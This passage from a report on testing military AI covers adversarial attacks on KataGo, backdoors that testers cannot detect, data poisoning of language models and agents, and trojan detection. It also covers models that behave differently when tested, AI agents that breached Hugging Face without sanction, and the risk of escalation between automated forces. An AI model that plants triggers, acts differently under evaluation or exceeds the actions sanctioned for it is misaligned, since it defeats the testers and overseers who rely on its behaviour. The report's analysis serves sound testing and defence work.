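Exercises with the watch officers show how the flotilla performs in the conditions it usually meets, but an enemy can look for the conditions in which it performs worst. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that checks a loan model on randomly chosen customers. The check measures accuracy well but will miss wrong answers on rare inputs. If the boats' recognition model fails on one picture in a million, a test on 10,000 random pictures has about a 1% chance of including such a picture. An enemy has to find one of these pictures only once and can then show it to every boat.

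In adversarial testing, testers act as the enemy and search for failures. This can be much faster than random sampling if each result hints at what to try next. Suppose that twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as low sun or white paint, affect a model, and that it fails only when all twenty are unfavourable. A random trial then has about a one-in-a-million (1 in 2²⁰) chance of finding the failure. But if each unfavourable condition slightly lowers the model's confidence, a tester can change one condition at a time, keep the changes that lower it, and reach the failure within 21 trials. A tester who sees only the model's label, and not its confidence, has no such hint and may have to try all of the roughly one million combinations. Real models are less orderly than this example.

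### A weak player that beat a superhuman program

A well-documented example of such a search comes from the board game Go, in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. The best Go programs are far stronger than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest program then available to the public. They could run its network on any position but could not read its weights. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against a frozen copy of KataGo.

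Their first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo when KataGo did not look ahead. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. When the researchers added a rule against early passing, this adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and captured the whole ring. KataGo was now looking far enough ahead to be much stronger than the best human players, but the adversary still won 97.3% of games against the original version and 95.7% against the repaired one. Even when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move, which takes over an hour on good home hardware, it lost 72% of 50 games.

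Both adversaries lose to amateur Go players. The trick is also simple enough for a person to learn. A Go expert on the team studied the games and then beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without a computer's help.

For most of a typical lost game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, often until one move before the capture. An officer relying on a similar estimate from a military system would get no useful warning. Ordinary use had not exposed the weaknesses either. Many enthusiasts and professionals had played KataGo since 2019, but Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited them.

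A highly skilled system can therefore still have gaps that an opponent can exploit. KataGo learned by playing against itself, and a copy of itself would have been unlikely to try the ring trick. The flotilla's software could have a similar gap if its developers trained it only against simulated drones they had designed themselves.

### Repairs that did not hold

KataGo's developers responded by starting a small share of its practice games from positions that contained the trap. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested later versions trained this way, along with two further defences. One of these alternated between training an attacker and training a defender for nine rounds. The table compares how well the old and new attacks worked against each defence.

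| Repair | Old attack's win rate | New attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| A rule against passing early | 0% | 95.7% |
| Practice on the trap, as tested in 2023 | 0% | 47% |
| More practice on the trap | 0% | 92% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few per cent | 90% |

The rows are not strictly comparable because KataGo looked ahead by different amounts in these games. Each repair stopped the attack it was designed for but failed against a new one. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring trick, and a human player would find them no harder to answer than the original. The third defence used a different type of network, which the ring trick also beat.

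The repairs did increase the computing power needed for attacks. *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' shorter account, reports that one new adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 version, but only 27% when KataGo examined sixteen times as many positions per move. The attacker in the last row of the table needed about a quarter of the computing power used to train the defender.

How far these results apply to weapons is uncertain. Wang and colleagues concede that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. Their adversary also played as many games as it needed against a copy of its victim, while a rival navy might see the boats only a few times a month. But Tseng and colleagues chose Go because it should favour the defender. The rules limit an attacker's moves, whereas an enemy at sea can change its paint, speed, formation and timing. A rival could also capture a boat, or practise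 on a similar commercial model that might share its weaknesses.

### Deceptive inputs, poisoned data and hidden triggers

The Go adversary beat KataGo by making legal moves, without tampering with the program. An enemy could similarly deceive a model through its sensors. For example, markings on a drone might lead the boats' model to label it a gull, although a person would still see a drone.

In data poisoning, an attacker gets false examples into the training data. This can lower the model's overall accuracy, which ordinary tests may reveal. It can also create a hidden trigger, known as a backdoor or trojan. The model behaves normally until it encounters a particular sign, such as a marking or a phrase, and then does what the attacker wants. Testers who don't know the sign are unlikely to include it in a trial by chance.

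Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that poisoning a large training dataset takes about the same number of documents as poisoning a small one. Researchers had assumed that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of the data. The study trained 72 language models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents intended to make the model produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

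A small number of poisoned documents is hard to find by sampling. If 10 million documents include 250 poisoned ones, an inspector who reads 1,000 at random has about a 2.5% chance of seeing any of them.

Gibberish is simple to plant, however, and would be obvious once it appeared. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a more dangerous behaviour. They poisoned 0.1% of the initial training text of three models, then trained each one on only clean data to become an AI agent that runs commands on a computer. They measured how often the agent produced the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts. When the trigger was text that could occur naturally on the victim's machine, the rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. Ordinary tests did not reveal the problem, because the poisoned models scored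 about the same as clean ones.

The attack succeeded much less often when the attacker had to insert an unusual trigger, working on 10.5% of requests with the largest model. The rate fell to 1.4% with only 2,500 poisoned documents, though this result comes from a single training run. Making a model take a harmful action therefore seems to require far more poisoned documents than making it produce gibberish.

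The evidence on model size is mixed. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026), poisoned text shifted models' preferences between named entities. After training to follow instructions, the smallest models kept about 40% of the shift and the larger ones kept less than 15%. This does not directly contradict the other two results, because even the largest model had only 1.3 billion parameters, and the poisoning changed a general preference rather than planting a hidden trigger.

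Adding clean data is not a reliable remedy for poisoned training data. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned examples with clean ones can strengthen their effect during fine-tuning, a later stage of training on a smaller dataset. The attack still needed a minimum number of poisoned examples. In one setting with 100,000 clean examples, the planted behaviour disappeared when the number of poisoned examples fell from 500 to 400.

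All four experiments used language models, so they are most relevant to AI agents and decision-support tools. The navy cannot use the figure of 250 documents to estimate how many false pictures it would take to poison the boats' recognition model.

### What testers can detect

A navy that buys a finished model may never see its training data. TrojAI, a programme that an American intelligence research agency started in 2020, therefore looked for ways to detect hidden triggers in the model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes two main methods. Weight analysis searches the model's weights for statistical oddities without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, when testers have comparable models for reference. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that would set off the hidden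 behaviour. It takes much more computing but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

Neither method transferred easily from one kind of AI to another, such as from images to language. Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection methods obsolete for today's large language models, because these models have too many possible inputs to search. They also call complete removal an unsolved problem. Engineers can weaken a trigger they have found, but they cannot be sure that nothing remains.

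A scan can still be useful if the navy treats its result as a change in the odds. Suppose, with invented figures, that 5% of models have a hidden trigger, and that a scan detects 80% of these but also raises an alarm on 10% of clean models. After a scan without an alarm, the chance of a trigger falls from 5% to about 1.2%. After an alarm it rises to about 30%, which justifies further investigation but does not prove sabotage.

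Better scans would not remove all the risk. Goldwasser and colleagues proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that a dishonest developer can add a trigger to any classifier so that testers who can only run it have no practical way to find even one input on which it differs from the clean version. For two simple kinds of model, the trigger stays hidden even from testers who have the full model and its training data. The proof concerns developers who control the training process, but Goldwasser and colleagues think an attacker who only poisons data would probably leave traces.

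Engineers can add random noise to each input to try to disrupt a trigger without having to detect it. But they need to know roughly how much the trigger changes the input, and a developer who knows about the noise can design a trigger to survive it. The navy therefore also has to consider who trained the model and who could have altered it.

A model can develop a similar weakness without any attacker by learning a misleading shortcut, such as relying on grey sky to recognise drones. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses natural trojans, and an enemy who discovers one can exploit it much like a planted trigger.

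### One flaw in a hundred boats

Copying a model to every boat also copies its weaknesses. Suppose the navy expands the invented flotilla to 100 boats, each with a 1% chance of failing on a given day. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly k boats fail is

C(100, k) × 0.01ᵏ × 0.99¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ,

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to choose k boats from 100. If all the boats instead share one flaw, which has a 1% chance of being triggered that day, they fail together or not at all.

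| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of failures | 1 | 1 |
| Chance that no boat fails | 37% | 99% |
| Chance that ten or more fail | Below 1 in 10 million | 1% |
| Chance that all 100 fail | Practically zero | 1% |

The expected loss is the same in both cases, but only the shared flaw could realistically leave the navy without a fleet. Tests on one boat at a time can't distinguish the two cases, because each boat fails on 1% of days in both. If the flaw is shared, even a trial with all 100 boats would show no failure on 99 days out of 100. The 1% figure also holds only if the trigger occurs by chance. An enemy who has found the trigger can choose the day, and the chance of losing the whole fleet that day may be close to 100%.

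The navy could put a second model, from a different developer, in half of its 100 boats. If each model has its own flaw, with an independent 1% chance of being triggered, the average loss is still one boat, but the chance of losing all 100 falls from 1% to 0.01%. The chance of losing exactly half is about 2%.

This works only if the two models have different flaws. In Go, people used the ring trick to beat several programs besides KataGo, including ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt. Wang and colleagues' adversary, which had trained only against KataGo, won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The programs shared a weakness, but attackers had to adapt their attack to exploit it reliably. The navy's two models could also share a weakness if their suppliers train on the same public images.

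A shared flaw can also make an accident look deliberate. The captain of a foreign patrol ship may suspect a fault if one boat turns towards his ship, but he is more likely to suspect an order if forty do so at the same moment.

### Why test teams search too little

Test teams often lack access to the model and its data. Reese and colleagues note that organisations that acquire models from outside vendors or public repositories may know little or nothing about how those models were trained. In the example with twenty conditions, testers would need about a million trials instead of 21 if the supplier withheld the confidence figures. The navy can avoid this with a contract that requires the supplier to provide access to the model, its scores and its training records.

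Reusing a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems, inflates scores in the same way as repeated testing on the same stored images. Reusing a list of known attacks can have the same effect. The repaired versions of KataGo would have passed a test based on the old attack but lost to a new one. Testers therefore need to develop new attacks against each version and withhold some of them from the developer.

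Secrecy limits who can take part in the search. Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue that AI researchers have been largely isolated from discussions of how to govern military AI, while armed forces worldwide worry that they lack AI expertise. Outsiders found KataGo's weaknesses because they could run the program freely. A navy has good reason not to publish its model, since an enemy could practise on it too. It could instead give outside specialists security clearances and pay them to break the system. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations have a dedicated team or certification body to do such testing before they deploy AI in critical systems. American cuts to independent test offices make such testing harder.

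A system may also behave differently during a test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that it had programmed diesel cars to recognise an emissions test and pollute less during it. A trained model could learn such a distinction without anyone intending it. If every practice drone has an orange recovery pack, the boats' model may learn to recognise the packs rather than the drones, and do well only in trials. A language model may recognise an artificial scenario from its wording. Testers can remove obvious markers, mix test cases into routine operations, and compare behaviour in trials with behaviour on patrol.

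### How hidden flaws could affect a crisis

Leaders who do not know about a flaw may take risks they would otherwise avoid. Puscas warns that people who misunderstand what a system can do may rely on it too much or too little, and that either mistake can contribute to escalation. A government that believes its 100 boats can hold the strait may refuse a compromise and discover the flaw only after fighting has begun. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that policymakers may overestimate AI weapons because they fear investing too little, and may even seek a conflict to test them in.

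An attacker can be overconfident too. A rival that has planted a trigger may expect the boats to fail on command, although retraining may have weakened or removed the trigger. Both governments could then enter a crisis, each believing it has the advantage.

If leaders suspect sabotage and fear that the enemy will disable their fleet at the start of a war, they may feel pressure to strike early, while it still works. But doubt can also make leaders cautious, because few would start a war with weapons that might fail. Which effect is stronger depends partly on whether striking first would avoid the suspected flaw.

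Suppose that a government thinks there is a 50% chance that its rival will attack. In invented units, it expects a loss of 70 from that attack if its own fleet works and 150 if sabotage disables it. If the rival does not attack, it loses nothing. Striking first costs 50 if the fleet works. With a chance s that the fleet is sabotaged, the expected loss from waiting is

0.5 × [70(1 − s) + 150s] = 35 + 40s.

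If s is 10%, waiting has an expected loss of 39 and is the better choice. If s is 50%, the expected loss from waiting rises to 55. A surprise first strike, before the enemy can activate the sabotage, still has an expected loss of 50, so the greater doubt makes attacking the better choice. But if the flaw would also disable the fleet in a first strike, with a loss of 150, the expected loss from striking rises to 100, and greater doubt strengthens the case for waiting.

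A government that suspects sabotage could also withdraw the boats, send crewed ships instead, or ask for time to investigate. These options make caution more likely if leaders learn of the suspicion early and have a substitute for the boats. A navy that has retired its crewed patrol ships would have fewer options. All of this reasoning is based on incentives, not on recorded crises, so it cannot show how often leaders would choose either course.

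Natural trojans are also dangerous because they make it harder to tell a flawed model from a sabotaged one. If an unusual glare on the water makes all the boats stop at once, the navy may not be able to tell an accident from the start of an attack. It could then retaliate against a rival that had done nothing, because of a fault in its own training data.

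## Testing groups of systems that work together

A flotilla of autonomous boats can fail all at once if every boat has the same flaw. It can also misbehave when no boat is flawed, because the boats react to each other. Testing the boats one at a time does not reveal this emergent behaviour. AI agents that divide a task among themselves pose the same difficulty.

### How local rules produce group behaviour

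Programmers can coordinate a swarm without a central controller by giving each unit a few rules about what it senses nearby. Suppose each of the twelve invented boats follows three rules: head for the nearest unidentified contact, stop 2 km from it, and stay at least 1 km from every other boat. In a trial with one boat, the boat approaches a ferry and waits 2 km away. If all twelve approach, the first few stop along the near side of a circle around the ferry, and later boats move round it until they find a gap. The circle has room for exactly twelve boats at that spacing, so the flotilla surrounds the ferry.

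No ring is written into any of the rules, and a programmer who read the code line by line would not find one. The navy has a separate rule that only one boat may come within 3 km of a crewed rival vessel, but it would not prevent the ring until the model had identified the ship.

The same ring would be useful around an enemy boat because it blocks every escape route. No officer has to assign positions, and if one boat sinks, the others can spread out to cover the gap. The rules also keep working when jamming cuts the link to shore, since each boat needs only the data from its own sensors. Designers who want these advantages want emergent behaviour, so testers have to establish that useful emergent behaviour is reliable and that harmful behaviour is unlikely.

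### Unpredictable drones and reliable swarms

Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, argues in the *Responsible AI Symposium* from West Point's Lieber Institute that unpredictable drones can form a more reliable swarm. He compares emergent behaviour to the way thousands of ants build a complex nest. His military example is the Hunter 2-S, a swarm of drones made by Halcon. It may be impossible to predict what one of these drones will do, but that unpredictability makes the swarm harder to defend against and so more likely to reach its objective. Trusilo concludes that evaluators must decide how much predictability they need, and whether they need it from each drone or from the swarm.

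He offers no test results, but arithmetic supports part of his case. If each of ten drones independently has a 60% chance of finding a target, the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.4¹⁰, or more than 99.9%. Unpredictability also helps against an enemy who learns. If a swarm always uses the same one of four approaches, a defender who can guard only one will learn which it is and stop the swarm, but a swarm that chooses at random will get through three times in four.

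Adding drones makes a mission more likely to succeed when only one drone has to succeed, but it also makes prohibited outcomes, such as an unintended engagement, more likely. If each of ten drones has a 0.1% chance of attacking the wrong target, the chance that at least one does so is about 1%. Extra drones also increase the chance of mission success by less if a single cause, such as a jammer, can stop them all.

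Trusilo also treats surprising the enemy and surprising the tester as the same thing. A random choice among four approaches surprises the defender, but testers know all four in advance and can try each one. Emergent behaviour can surprise both the defender and the testers. A navy can therefore get much of the benefit Trusilo describes by programming random choices within tested limits. It still needs evidence of how each drone behaves wherever that drone can use force.

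### Too many combinations to test

Testers might try every combination of units, but the number of combinations grows very quickly. Among n units there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. The number of groups of two or more is

2ⁿ − n − 1,

because each unit is either in a group or out of it, and the n single units and the empty group don't count.

| Units | Pairs | Groups of two or more | Time to test each group once, at ten a day |
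|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,013 | 3 months |
| 12 | 66 | 4,083 | 13 months |
| 20 | 190 | 1,048,555 | 287 years |

If the boats are identical, testers don't need to test every group in these counts. Any three boats should behave like any other three in the same positions, so twenty boats form groups of only nineteen different sizes, from two to twenty. But AI agents usually have different roles, and testers must also consider which agents can message each other. Ten agents have 45 possible links, and if each link can be open or closed, there are 2⁴⁵, or about 35 trillion, possible networks.

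Testers may not know how many agents there will be if the agents can copy themselves. Help Net Security's *US Army is developing AI agents that could strike enemy networks* (2026) describes a planned Army tool whose agents would find other computers on a network and copy themselves onto them. It is not known whether a working version exists.

Testing only pairs would save much time, but it assumes that faults involve no more than two units. Richard and colleagues warn that nobody has validated this kind of assumption for AI agents. The assumption can fail even in a simple swarm. Suppose each of twelve boats joins an approach whenever two others are already heading for the same contact. If two boats mistook the same patch of glare for a drone, the other ten would join them. Tests with one or two boats could not reveal this, because the rule only takes effect with a third.

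### What established tests assume about AI agents

In a typical group of AI agents, an orchestrator splits a goal into tasks, gives them to subagents and combines their answers. In ordinary software, engineers fix the format and meaning of messages between components in advance, so testers can check them. AI agents often write to each other in everyday language, which the receiving agent has to interpret. Testers of a single agent therefore cannot know exactly what it will receive from the others.

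In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues asked how well existing military test methods work for such agents. They extracted 240 practices from 26 documents and looked for the assumptions about the system under test that each method depends on. They found eight, all of which AI agents weaken, and proposed ten narrower claims that testers might still be able to support. The table groups them in the study's four categories.

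| Category | What established tests assume | What testers might still show |
|---|---|---|
| Specifiability | Testers can set bounds on behaviour, list the inputs and fix the set of connected systems | The agent has one limited role; testers can recognise a bad plan even if the final answer looks good; software checks the most consequential actions against rules first |
| Stability | Repeated trials sample the same process; results stay valid until a declared change; the goal stays fixed | Testers can tell a real change from random variation, find its cause and correct it in time |
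| Composability | Tests of the parts are a reliable guide to the whole | Testers can measure how the group departs from its parts, observe its internal messages, trace failures to their origin and detect emergent behaviour |
| Supervisability | An operator understands the system and can intervene in time | No claims yet |

A navy using this approach might claim that its planning agents only draft patrol schedules, and that conventional software rejects any schedule that takes a boat outside the patrol box. It would not claim that the agents are reliable in general. Testers could check the claim about the software without predicting everything the agents might write.

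The study identifies gaps in public documents, mostly from the United States, the United Kingdom and NATO. Classified programmes may have filled some of these gaps, and test teams may have informal methods that no document describes. Richard and colleagues inferred the weaknesses of the old test methods by comparing descriptions of them with the properties of AI agents. They ran no experiments, so the study gives good reasons to doubt these methods but does not measure how often they fail.

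### Four ways for a group to go wrong

Richard and colleagues describe four ways a group of systems can fail even when each part passes its own tests. One is emergence, as when the boats surround the ferry. Another is joint inconsistency, in which outputs that are valid separately contradict each other when combined. In their invented example, one subagent plans supplies, another plans strikes and a third plans intelligence collection. Each plan is sound on its own, but the three plans assume different positions and timings for the forces.

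The supply agent might, for instance, keep the boats in port until a tanker arrives on Tuesday, while the strike agent sends them out on Monday night. A tester who examined either plan alone would find nothing wrong. Staff officers drawing up the plans together would probably notice the conflict while talking, but the orchestrator now coordinates the plans, so that informal check is gone.

Propagation is the spread of an error from agent to agent, with each repetition making it seem better supported. Suppose a radar agent reports a 70% chance that a contact is hostile. Three other agents pass this on to the orchestrator without saying where it came from. If the orchestrator starts from even odds and treats the three messages as independent reports, it calculates the chance as

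0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) ≈ 0.93.

The orchestrator's confidence is now 93%, although the only evidence is still one radar report. Bloomberg News reports that, under the revised American targeting doctrine, AI is also expected to compare data from several platforms to check whether information is true. This will help only if the software tracks where each item came from.

According to Richard and colleagues, whether an error grows or fades depends more on how the agents are connected than on the error itself. Larwood and colleagues note that several unstable components in a row can amplify a small change. An alarm that switches on above 50% confidence and off below it may switch back and forth with every wave, and each switch could send a new order down the chain. If the alarm switches on only above 60% and off only below 40%, small variations have no effect.

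The remaining pathway is configuration, since the same agents can perform differently when engineers connect them differently. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the choice of framework (the software that connects the agents) affected performance about as much as the choice of model. If a navy tests its agents in one arrangement and deploys them in another, its test results may therefore be much less useful.

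### Experiments and run-to-run noise

Experiments with groups of AI agents come mostly from civilian research, and they show how hard it is to measure the effects of coordination. In *How Much Coordination Gain Is Real?*, Kaliyev and Maryanskyy (2026) compared ways for agents to learn from each other's failures. They had a small language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, attempt each of 100 simulated customer-service tasks for a shop, such as cancelling an order, twice. After a failed first attempt, the software stored the agent's last three actions. On the second attempt, one version gave the agent a summary of those actions, another warned it if it repeated one, and a third shared nothing.

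On second attempts, all three versions succeeded 54% of the time. On first attempts, no failures had yet been stored, so the versions should have performed alike, but the version that shared nothing beat the one with warnings by 10 percentage points. When the researchers repeated the whole experiment, this gap was zero. The largest gap between any two versions was 18 points in the first run, which was statistically significant on a standard test. In the second run, that gap was 3 points in the other direction.

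Some of the variation came from the model, which can produce different responses to the same request. A small difference in the simulated customer's first message could then change the rest of the conversation.

Kaliyev and Maryanskyy compared this noise with ten published gains from better coordination. Seven of the gains were smaller than 12 points, the upper end of their estimate for the difference between two versions that should have performed alike. Richard and colleagues conclude from this that the effects testers need to detect in a group are smaller than the group's run-to-run variation.

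The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. The noise level came from one model and one set of tasks. It was close to zero in a small trial with airline tasks and reached 20 points in another with a larger model. The ten gains came from eight papers that used other models and tasks, and Kaliyev and Maryanskyy call the comparison illustrative. Some of the gains may well be real. Still, the experiment gives testers a strong reason to compare a system with itself before comparing it with anything else.

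Detecting small improvements also requires large trials. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy calculate that testers need 1,565 tasks for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 50% to 55%, but only 93 for each version if the rise is to 70%. To detect the same five-point improvement from new coordinating software, the flotilla's engineers would need 3,130 live interceptions across the two versions, which would take more than ten months at ten a day.

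Researchers also disagree about how many failures coordination causes. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives failure rates of 41% to 87% for groups of language-model agents in commercial use and attributes most of the failures to coordination. Kaliyev and Maryanskyy cite an analysis of more than 1,600 recorded runs in which coordination breakdowns caused about 37% of failures, more than any other category. The two estimates may reflect different definitions, since a badly divided task can count as a fault in either the instructions or the coordination. To isolate the effect of coordination, the first paper proposes keeping the model, tools and prompts the same and changing only how the agents work together.

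Combining AI systems can have effects too large to be noise. Richard and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt in which an attacker tried to obtain unsafe outputs from two language models. The attacker succeeded less than 3% of the time with either model alone, but 43% of the time using both together. Because the attacker combined the models deliberately, the result does not show how often a cooperating group would become unsafe by accident. In July 2026, however, AI agents under evaluation breached the AI company Hugging Face, coordinating in ways their testers had not sanctioned. Help Net Security notes that nobody had instructed them to carry out the breach.

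### Tests of the whole group

Testers can plant a known error and follow it through the group. In the flotilla, they could feed a false contact to one boat, then to two, and count how many others join the approach. The second trial would expose the rule that draws in the other ten. With AI agents, they could alter one message and record which agents notice the error, which repeat it and which act on it. Richard and colleagues suggest choosing the errors from a published list of 14 failure types.

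They also suggest repeating the same scenarios with different numbers of agents, links and coordination methods. Testers can then compare the group's results with those expected from its members' individual scores. If three subagents each independently produce a sound plan 95% of the time, all three plans will be sound in about 86% of cases. If only 60% of the combined plans are usable, most of the extra failures must come from how the agents work together.

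Separate checking agents can inspect each message before passing it on. They can catch a missing date or an impossible speed, but may still pass a false report that is in the correct format. For conflicts like the one between the supply and strike plans, the navy could require each subagent to list its assumed dates and positions in a fixed format. A conventional program could then compare the lists, but it would catch conflicts only between assumptions that someone had thought to include in the format.

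A new member can invalidate the group's earlier test results even if it passes its own tests. Reid and colleagues warned in 2025 that "a collection of safe agents does not guarantee a safe collection of agents". Richard and colleagues quote this warning and therefore recommend re-examining the evidence for the whole group whenever its members or structure change. Most of these methods are still experimental, and many come from papers that have not yet been peer-reviewed. They also need to be tested under command-and-control conditions.

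### The Pentagon's Agent Network

The United States is already building a large network of this kind. On 25 June 2026, the Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) announced Agent Network. Its AI agents are meant to scan intelligence and operational systems continuously and give commanders options "within seconds". MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* reports that the network will first be used for military decision-making and predictive targeting, and that units will draw on its shared agents instead of building their own tools.

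Officials have published very little about the testing of Agent Network. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* promises "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight" throughout development and use, but gives no test methods, pass marks or results. Outsiders cannot tell whether testers will examine the agents separately or as a group, or how they will treat existing test evidence when a new agent joins.

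The Department also states that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. This limit removes one way an unintended engagement could start, but choosing among three options does not correct a mistake if all three depend on the same misidentified ship.

Keeping track of the agents may also be difficult. Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) quotes an unnamed intelligence security official on the wider spread of agents through the Department, where people can now build their own. The official, who does not work on Agent Network, called monitoring every agent's performance a major challenge and thought governing all of them would be nearly impossible. This is one person's view, but without a current list of agents, testers could not know which group to test.

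Army Cyber Command has described a more cautious method for a separate project, a team of AI agents that works on the Army's computer networks. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said in October 2026 that people check the agents' work every day, retrain them where necessary and gradually decide what they may do alone. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) quotes him as saying that a person still supervises all the work. Daily checks can reveal problems that nobody anticipated in trials. But retraining one agent changes the messages the others receive, so the people checking its work also need to recheck the whole team's output.

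## Opposing systems that react to each other

A navy can test its own automated boats together before deploying them, but at sea they will also meet a rival's boats, and each side's software will react to the other's actions. According to the "flash war" argument, these reactions could turn a minor incident between two automated forces into serious fighting before anyone could intervene. Scharre used the phrase in Foreign Policy (2018), by analogy with the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices collapsed within minutes.

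### From normal accidents to flash war

The argument grew out of the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of industrial accidents. In *Normal Accidents*, Perrow argued that serious accidents are inevitable in systems that are both complex and tightly coupled. In a complex system, parts interact in ways nobody foresaw, and tight coupling leaves operators no time to respond.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) illustrates the theory with the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant. Moisture from a leaking seal shut off two cooling pumps. Emergency pumps started, but someone had left a valve closed, and a repair tag hid the light that would have shown this. As pressure rose in the reactor, a relief valve opened automatically and then stuck, and its indicator light failed. All this took 13 seconds. The operators found the closed valve after eight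 minutes and the stuck one after two hours and twenty minutes. Engineers could have prevented each fault, but nobody had predicted the combination.

Scharre sees the same pattern in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003 and thinks an enemy makes it worse. Everyone in a power plant wants it to run safely, but an enemy hides how its systems work, looks for ways to make the other side's systems fail, and leaves less time for decisions.

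Perrow's theory does not give an accident rate. If a dangerous interaction occurs once in 10,000 encounters, the chance of at least one in 5,000 encounters is about 39%. If it occurs once in 10 million, the chance is 0.05%. Either accident is "inevitable" over a long enough period, but a navy would treat the two risks very differently. Scharre also accepts that nuclear power and space flight have become safer since the 1970s.

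In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, Altmann and Sauer (2017) extend the argument from accidents to relations between states. They describe a severe political crisis in which two opposing swarms operate close together and their software must respond to signs of attack within a split second. A malfunction, an unexpected move or sunlight mistaken for a rocket flame could trigger a response, which could start a war or escalate one already under way.

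The argument depends on six premises, and it is easier to judge when they are stated separately.

| Premise | In the invented strait | The premise fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Speed wins, so forces automate their replies | The navy lets boats return fire without asking the watch officer | Commanders accept slower replies |
| Opposing systems are close together | The two flotillas patrol 1 km apart | Each side keeps its distance |
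| A false sign of attack can start an exchange | A boat's model mistakes glare for gunfire | The software waits for confirmation |
| Replies grow stronger | The boats fire more shots than they receive | One side's restraint outweighs the other's overreaction |
| Nobody stops the exchange in time | The shooting ends before either officer understands it | The exchange is slow, or the systems stop themselves |
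| The clash spreads | A government answers its losses by attacking a port | Leaders treat the clash as an accident |

The evidence for the premise about speed is mainly statements by officials. In 2016 General Paul Selva, then the second most senior American officer, found AI "very compelling" where "speed is of the essence" (quoted in slides by Scharre, 2018). Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, said the same year that the United States would delegate lethal authority only for things faster than human reactions, such as cyber warfare (cited by Altmann and Sauer). But he added that a competitor might be more willing to delegate, and that the United States would then have to decide how to compete.

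NTI's *Risky Business* reports Horowitz's point that a country fighting at machine speed may win a conflict faster but may also lose it faster. The risk of a faster defeat could make leaders more cautious or persuade them to automate even more of their responses. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, warn that the need to fight at machine speed, together with automation bias, could make unintended escalation more likely. They also expect that autonomous systems, if used well, could give leaders more time to decide in a nuclear crisis.

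### Loop gain and a $23.7 million book

The premise about stronger replies can be expressed as loop gain, the factor by which one full round of action and reaction multiplies the original action. The exchange grows if loop gain is above 1 and dies away if it is below 1.

Two booksellers on Amazon provided a clear example in 2011. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his biology laboratory went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. Eisen worked out that both sellers were using programs to set their prices. As The Register (2011) reports, the seller profnath set its price once a day at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. The loop gain was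 therefore

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.2684,

and both prices rose by about 27% a day. Starting from the $1.73 million copy, ten full rounds and one last markup give

$1,730,045.91 × 1.2684¹⁰ × 1.2706 ≈ $23.7 million.

This matches the peak price on 18 April 2011, which Black Gate's *Why Amazon Lists Books For Over $20 Million* gives as $23,698,655.93.

Against a rival with a fixed price, either program would have changed its price once and stopped. Profnath's would have settled 0.17% below the rival's price, and bordeebook's 27% above it. A seller who tested either program this way would have found nothing wrong. Either seller could have prevented the spiral alone by changing its own rule, but if bordeebook had kept its rule, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook's price by more than 21%.

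Someone at profnath eventually noticed and cut the price to $106.23, and bordeebook's program followed with $134.97. This reset the prices but not the gain, the factor by which they grew each round. If both sellers had kept their rules, profnath's price would have passed $1 million again after 39 more rounds. Similarly, a ceasefire between two automated forces would leave the cause of the fighting in place if neither side changed its software.

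### The same loop at sea

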